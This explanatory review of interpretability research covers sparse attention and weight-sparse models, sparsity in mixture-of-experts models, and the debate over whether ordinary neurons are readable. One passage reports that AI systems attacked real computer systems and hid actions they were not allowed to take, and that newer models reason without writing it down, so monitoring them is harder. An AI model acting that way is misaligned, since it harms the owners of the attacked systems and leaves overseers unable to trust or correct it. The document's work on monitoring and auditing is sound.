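Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks. The drop in performance is small. An increase of 0.04 in the loss means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 4% lower.

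An attention head has 2,080 possible links in a text of 64 tokens, since each token can attend to itself and every earlier token. With 0.22% of these links active, a typical head has only about five, so most tokens receive nothing from it. A method that kept a fixed number of links per token could not be this sparse, because even one link per token would make 64.

The total number of active links can still be large. GPT-2's 144 heads would have about 660 on such a text, and OLMo's 1,024 heads would have roughly 590,000 on a text of 512 tokens. A person therefore still needs to find the few links that matter for a particular prediction.

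To see whether this had become easier, Draye and colleagues ranked the components by their effect on the answer, using activation patching on pairs of prompts with different answers. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked components that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

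One task was to copy the next letter of a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The heads that mattered in the sparse GPT-2 were mostly induction heads, a familiar kind that looks back to the earlier occurrence and copies what came next. Accounting for the same behaviour in the original GPT-2 required many more heads.

Sparse links show where information goes more clearly than they show what it means. The queries, keys, values and MLP layers still use dense weights, and the residual stream can hold many concepts in superposition. Draye and colleagues therefore combined the method with cross-layer transcoders to extract features. Having fewer active heads made it easier to see which heads connected one feature to another. However, cross-layer transcoders can hide intermediate steps, as in the toy network discussed earlier.

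The circuits were also found in the retrained model, and the original may work differently. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. If so, retraining may have removed the redundant parts and kept the original mechanisms. The two models make similar predictions, but that doesn't prove they share mechanisms, because retraining could have created new ones. This would matter less if developers used the sparse model in place of the original, which is more realistic here than with weight-sparse models because so little performance is lost.

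### Dense outputs and sparse experts

A model can be partly sparse. The weight-sparse Python models, for example, include a dense table of token pairs. A model could go further and combine a sparse core with a full dense output head, and the core might then need fewer weights for the same loss. But a large dense head could combine the core's activations in complicated ways, so a person who understood the core might still be unable to predict the output.

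Mixture-of-experts models save computation in a way that suits GPUs. For each token, they select blocks of weights called experts. These blocks are dense, so the GPU's Tensor Cores can process them efficiently.

Gao and colleagues' suggestion to combine experts with weight sparsity is therefore partly about saving compute. They hope it would also make models easier to read, by analogy with their finding that weight sparsity allowed more neurons to be active at once before they became polysemantic. They propose this as future work, so it is not yet evidence that larger sparse models can stay readable.

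Ordinary mixture-of-experts models can already have quite sparse activity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Goodfire tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the others to zero, but they did not change one expert that processes every token. This raised the loss by only 2.9%.

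inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same 2.9% limit to compare 23 open models. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Larger models can therefore be sparser in percentage terms and still leave a person with much more to read.

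### Small models as guides to large ones

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI do not expect to train their most capable models with sparse weights. In their announcement, they say their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. They think such a model could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition.

One proposal is to build a series of readable models of increasing ability and search them for circuit motifs, which are patterns of computation that recur across models. One candidate, from the bracket circuit, is to average a signal over the text and compare the average with a threshold. If many sparse models used this motif, researchers would have a specific mechanism to look for in a large dense model.

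The same motif can involve different components in different models. The example Sheng and Fu traced through different components of a dense and a sparse model is compatible with shared motifs, but one example is weak support. Researchers might also find a familiar motif because they are looking for it. The pruning search found a small circuit even for a task that made no sense, so they would have to test any match by intervening in the large model.

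The approach could also fail because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, more capable models may perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even if a simple description exists, a neuron-by-neuron account of the circuit could be so long that only an automated system could read it. Sparse circuits might help such a system by giving it simpler parts to describe.

### Where interpretability teams are putting their effort

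*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, distinguishes six orientations in interpretability research. Two of them are "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers develop safety interventions and measure them on specific tasks. Training fully readable sparse models belongs to the ambitious kind, while two of the best-known industrial teams have shifted towards more immediate uses.

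Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers directly important for making advanced AI go well. Among these, it chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had focused mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to basic research on how models think and generalise.

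One reason is that people may become less able to monitor models by reading their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team therefore wants to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

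The team also needs to investigate past misconduct. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find the cause, investigators need to know what influenced a model's decision in a particular case.

Monitoring and investigations don't require a readable account of the whole model. A reliable signal of concealed intent, for example, could be useful even if most of the network remained unexplained. Working on large dense models now is therefore easier to justify than waiting for sparse models to catch up. Still, Anthropic has not abandoned research on mechanisms, and it published its study of interference weights only a few months before the announcement.

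OpenAI has also shown interest in reading dense models directly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers on the Goodfire neuron study. Cammarata argues that ordinary neurons are much more readable than most researchers believed. He says about 90% have one main function when their positive and negative activations are considered separately.

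## Is sparsity what makes a network readable?

Sparsity makes a network easier to read, but it doesn't guarantee readability and may not be necessary. A network can be very sparse and still be hard to read if it is sparse in quantities that mean nothing to people. In October and November 2026, researchers at two companies reported that neurons in ordinary language models, which nobody had forced to be sparse, are much easier to read than most of the field had assumed.

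### Guessing how the world divides up

The LessWrong forum essay *Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?* argues that researchers can't make a network readable by choosing a format for it in advance. It says the world has a preferred "ontology", meaning a way of dividing it into parts and properties, and that a network trained on the world largely divides it up the same way. Choosing a format beforehand therefore means guessing that ontology, which the essay compares to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city.

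A network made of decision trees would not necessarily be readable, even though a person can follow a single tree. Random forests, which combine many trees, were popular in the 2000s and were about as hard to read as today's neural networks. People often found some structure they could understand, but they couldn't tell what a forest's parts represented just by looking at it.

The essay accepts that the world is sparse in some sense, but anyone training a sparse network must still choose which quantities should be sparse and how to measure their sparsity. A common choice is to penalize the sum of the activations' absolute values. This is convenient for training, but nobody has observed that the world is organised to keep this sum small. If the choice is wrong, the network will look like a mess, with almost no hint of what to change.

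### Ten water tanks

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of quantities. Suppose a pipe joins two water tanks, and every hour each tank's level moves halfway to the average of the two:

$$x_1' = 0.75\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2, \qquad x_2' = 0.25\,x_1 + 0.75\,x_2$$

Each new level depends on both old ones, so this rule has four nonzero weights. If we instead describe the tanks by their total $s = x_1 + x_2$ and their difference $d = x_1 - x_2$, the rule becomes $s' = s$ and $d' = 0.5\,d$, which has only two nonzero weights.

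| | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| After 1 hour | 7 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| After 2 hours | 6.5 | 5.5 | 12 | 1 |

If ten tanks each move halfway to their shared average every hour, a network needs 100 weights to apply this rule to their levels, but only 10 to apply it to their total and nine differences. The network would need extra weights to convert the levels into these quantities and back, but only once, however many hours ahead it predicts. For long predictions, a penalty on weights would therefore favour the total and the differences.

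However, the hourly rule is equally sparse for many sets of nine differences. Tank 1 minus tank 2 halves every hour, but so does any combination whose coefficients add up to zero, such as three times tank 1, minus twice tank 4, minus tank 9. Only the conversion weights favor the simpler combinations, so the network's hourly rule could be as sparse as possible and still use quantities that no person would think to look for.

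The sparsest description also depends on what happens to the tanks. Pouring a litre into tank 1 changes only one level, but it changes the total and every difference that includes tank 1. So although the total and differences are a sparse description of the flow between tanks, the levels are a sparser description of pouring.

The two-tank system also shows that a neuron can look polysemantic without superposition. A neuron that holds the level of tank 1 responds to both the total and the difference, so to someone who thinks in those terms, it would seem to mix two concepts. There is no superposition, though, because there are two neurons for two concepts and the concepts' directions are at right angles. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on an AI alignment forum, lists this as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

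### A DNA model with unexpected neurons

A commenter on the LessWrong essay had met a similar problem after spending months designing a DNA language model to be readable. The commenter hoped to find one neuron for each of two known patterns, called CRP and FNR, which are both 22 bases long. Instead, the model had a group of neurons that were each active at a single position within the patterns. It represented CRP well but had no use for a single direction that stood for the whole pattern. (The Sudoku network described earlier was similar in that it kept no record of which digit a cell held.)

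The commenter's most useful tool was a table comparing the activations at every pair of positions in the DNA. Their similarity often depended mainly on the distance between the positions. The commenter doubted that any obvious kind of sparsity could have made this pattern as clear.

This case supports the essay's claim that people are bad at guessing an ontology, but not the claim that a wrong guess leaves only a mess. Many of the model's neurons were easy to interpret once the commenter looked at them, and that was enough to make the model useful for finding functional patterns in DNA.

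### Can crude guesses improve?

One of the researchers behind the weight-sparse Python models made a broader version of this argument in reply to the essay. Sparse autoencoders rely on only one crude assumption, that few features are active at a time. If an assumption had to be nearly perfect to be useful, sparse autoencoders should have produced random sparse garbage, but their features seem "closer to the true ontology than the neurons are". Weight sparsity adds a second crude assumption, that each feature interacts with few others, and circuits became simpler still. On this view, researchers can keep adding constraints and check each time whether the network gets easier to read.

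Another commenter had not tried minimising the number of nonzero weights, because it didn't fit their picture of how networks compute. They offered weak evidence for the approach, writing that the results seemed "maybe" better than they had predicted the previous February, though they had not finished digesting the paper.

The disagreement is about how much researchers learn from a failed attempt to read a network. The essay says they learn only that they failed. Circuit size gives more information, because it shows whether one model is closer to being readable than another. It can also mislead, since a pruning search found a small circuit even for a nonsensical task. Using a circuit to predict the full model's mistakes on long lists was a more trustworthy test, but researchers had to understand the circuit first.

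A third commenter proposed better predictions as another sign of a good constraint. In this view, a light penalty hardly changes a network and a heavy one severely impairs it, unless the penalty matches how the world is organised. A matching penalty should improve the network's predictions because training would have fewer wrong options to search through.

By this standard, weight sparsity is at best part of the answer, because reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width made the Python models predict worse. The extra computation these models need is weaker evidence against it. Much of that computation comes from hardware and unoptimised code, which is why the researcher behind the models called the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times "quite pessimistic". Sparse attention does better, since SPARTAN predicted about as well as an ordinary transformer in scenes where few objects interact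 at once.

### The cat-and-car neuron, revisited

Ordinary networks may not need imposed sparsity to be readable. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes this case in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons and superposition, some of which he helped discover.

Several of them come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata now attributes this to faults in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools, which made the problem look worse. He retrained the network with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained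 network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the small versions should have packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

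Another influential example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to new inputs related to the ones it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

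The essay's estimates of how many neurons in language models are interpretable are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the essay, he estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

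The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The audit looked only at earlier text, so it missed that some of the neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says readers shouldn't rely heavily on any single score.

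Superposition clearly can happen in the toy networks that stored five features in two dimensions, but these results challenge the assumption that it explains most polysemantic neurons in real networks. The retrained image classifier is the strongest evidence because only the architecture changed. However, calling a neuron "easy to interpret" is a judgement about its label, and doesn't by itself show that the label predicts what the neuron will do.

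### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

The companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues, tests whether descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model discussed earlier. Each neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or negative.

As described earlier, the researchers first removed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it would rise by 0.058, making the correct token typically about 6% less likely. Reasoning seems to have suffered more than this average suggests, because the researchers restored it by bringing back activations that are the product of two negative numbers.

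They then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". A neuron can respond to varied text but have a single mode if it does the same job each time. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were still polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

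AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also ablated the neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could undo. New text written with the help of the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

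The 95% result comes from a fairly easy test. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so the description "responds to Colorado" would pass easily even if the neuron also responded to Utah. The replacement test is harder because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token. But it covers only strong activations, and more than a quarter of the damage remained. These neurons are therefore partly readable by the definition used here, and more so when they fire strongly.

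### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked mainly at what neurons contribute to a model's output. Whenever a neuron fires, it pushes the residual stream along a fixed vector, in one direction or the other. Shone and Dunlap found that this push contained two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

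One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, shows why this can differ from earlier results. It pushes the model toward outputting "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes hacking with the Bible if judged by its inputs, but has a single function if judged by its output. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

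The 1% figure therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input. We can also know that a neuron adds "John" without knowing when it will fire, so a full description must include both its inputs and its output.

The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool that translates each vector into concepts. The lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect later computation, averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The lens could miss a vector's second concept or produce a spurious one, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

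Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If every layer had its own format, a reader would have to work out again what the same vector means in each layer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received further training.

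### Quiet neurons and missing connections

The sparsity in these studies differs from the kind Gao and colleagues impose. In an ordinary network, most neurons may have little effect on a given token, but different neurons matter for different tokens, and the connections between them remain dense. A weight-sparse model has the same few connections for every token.

Even with a perfect label for every neuron in a dense model, a person would still have to find out which connections between neurons matter. If 320 neurons matter in each of two layers, they form 102,400 pairs across the layers. Nearly every pair has some direct connection, because the vector one neuron writes is rarely exactly perpendicular to the vector the other reads. In the weight-sparse circuit for closing strings, by contrast, the two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the whole model.

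Natural sparsity is practical because the capable models people already use have it. If Goodfire's results hold up, developers would have less reason to impose weight sparsity just to get readable neurons. The better reason would be to get connections that people can follow.

### Which text and which network?

The 92.2% figure leaves out the expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculate that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule when that expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12% at the same increase in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model, which is dense, needs about 286,000 neurons per token, far too many for a person to read even if they all have good labels.

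Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may look simple partly because of how the model sorts tokens among its experts. If an expert receives mostly legal text, its neurons will respond to a narrow range of tokens, even if they would respond more broadly to other text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own sorting, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where sorting depends much less on the token itself.

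How well a description of a network works also depends on the kind of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers care most about unexpected behaviour in new situations, where descriptions that work on familiar text may fail. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

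This is a serious gap for a neuron like the Colorado neuron, whose second mode is rare. A description can score well on average and fail completely on the few passages about tornadoes, which may be the important ones for an auditor.

Other researchers still see single neurons as a poor choice for explaining networks. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that many neurons respond to several, often unrelated patterns, so a single description of such a neuron is bound to be vague. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations of AlexNet than the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. This result doesn't contradict Cammarata, because AlexNet dates from 2012 and he argues that older architectures produced messy neurons.

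Researchers who use learned dictionaries do not seem to have published a detailed reply to the Goodfire work. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for dictionaries, that superposition can undermine explanations of single neurons. It compares the two approaches in experiments with people, but on image networks. To settle the dispute, both sides would need to describe neurons and dictionary features from the same modern language model and test the descriptions on the same new text.

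That comparison would need careful controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict social emotions, because it had not corrected for the huge number of comparisons. The paper points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give similarly plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Neuron descriptions need such controls too, and Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline when they studied how neurons compute.

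### From neurons to a world model

A neuron's label usually describes one small part of what the network computes, and the network's representation of a world state combines many such parts. In Othello-GPT, researchers could write rules for many of the neurons in one layer, but they read the board most accurately from directions that many neurons write to. Knowing what each neuron does would not immediately tell someone which squares hold white pieces.

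Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests that information can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This may not hold for an Othello board, which changes with every move, whereas a fact about a city stays the same as the model reads.

Some evidence suggests that dense neurons can also help track changing situations. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a 20-hour study of the small model Gemma-2-2B, looked only at neurons with large effects on the model's output. Some had stable roles across prompts, such as tracking who or what the text was about. The study concludes that sparsity is helpful but not strictly necessary for limited kinds of interpretation.

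Even perfect labels for every neuron would leave out the attention layers. For example, the proposed circuit for remembering a variable's type contains no MLP neurons, so someone who read only those labels would miss it.

A network with readable neurons may still have an inconsistent world model. The Manhattan network could have had a readable neuron for every intersection and still have implied a map with impossible streets. To find the error, a person would have to read how the intersections connect, and the dense weights make that difficult.

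One test that testingthewaters proposes would address this directly. Researchers would generate a random process with hidden states, show a language model a list of recent observations, and ask it to predict the next one. Knowing the true hidden state, they could check whether the neurons' descriptions reveal what the model has inferred about it. The process would be new each time, so the model could not rely on memorised facts.
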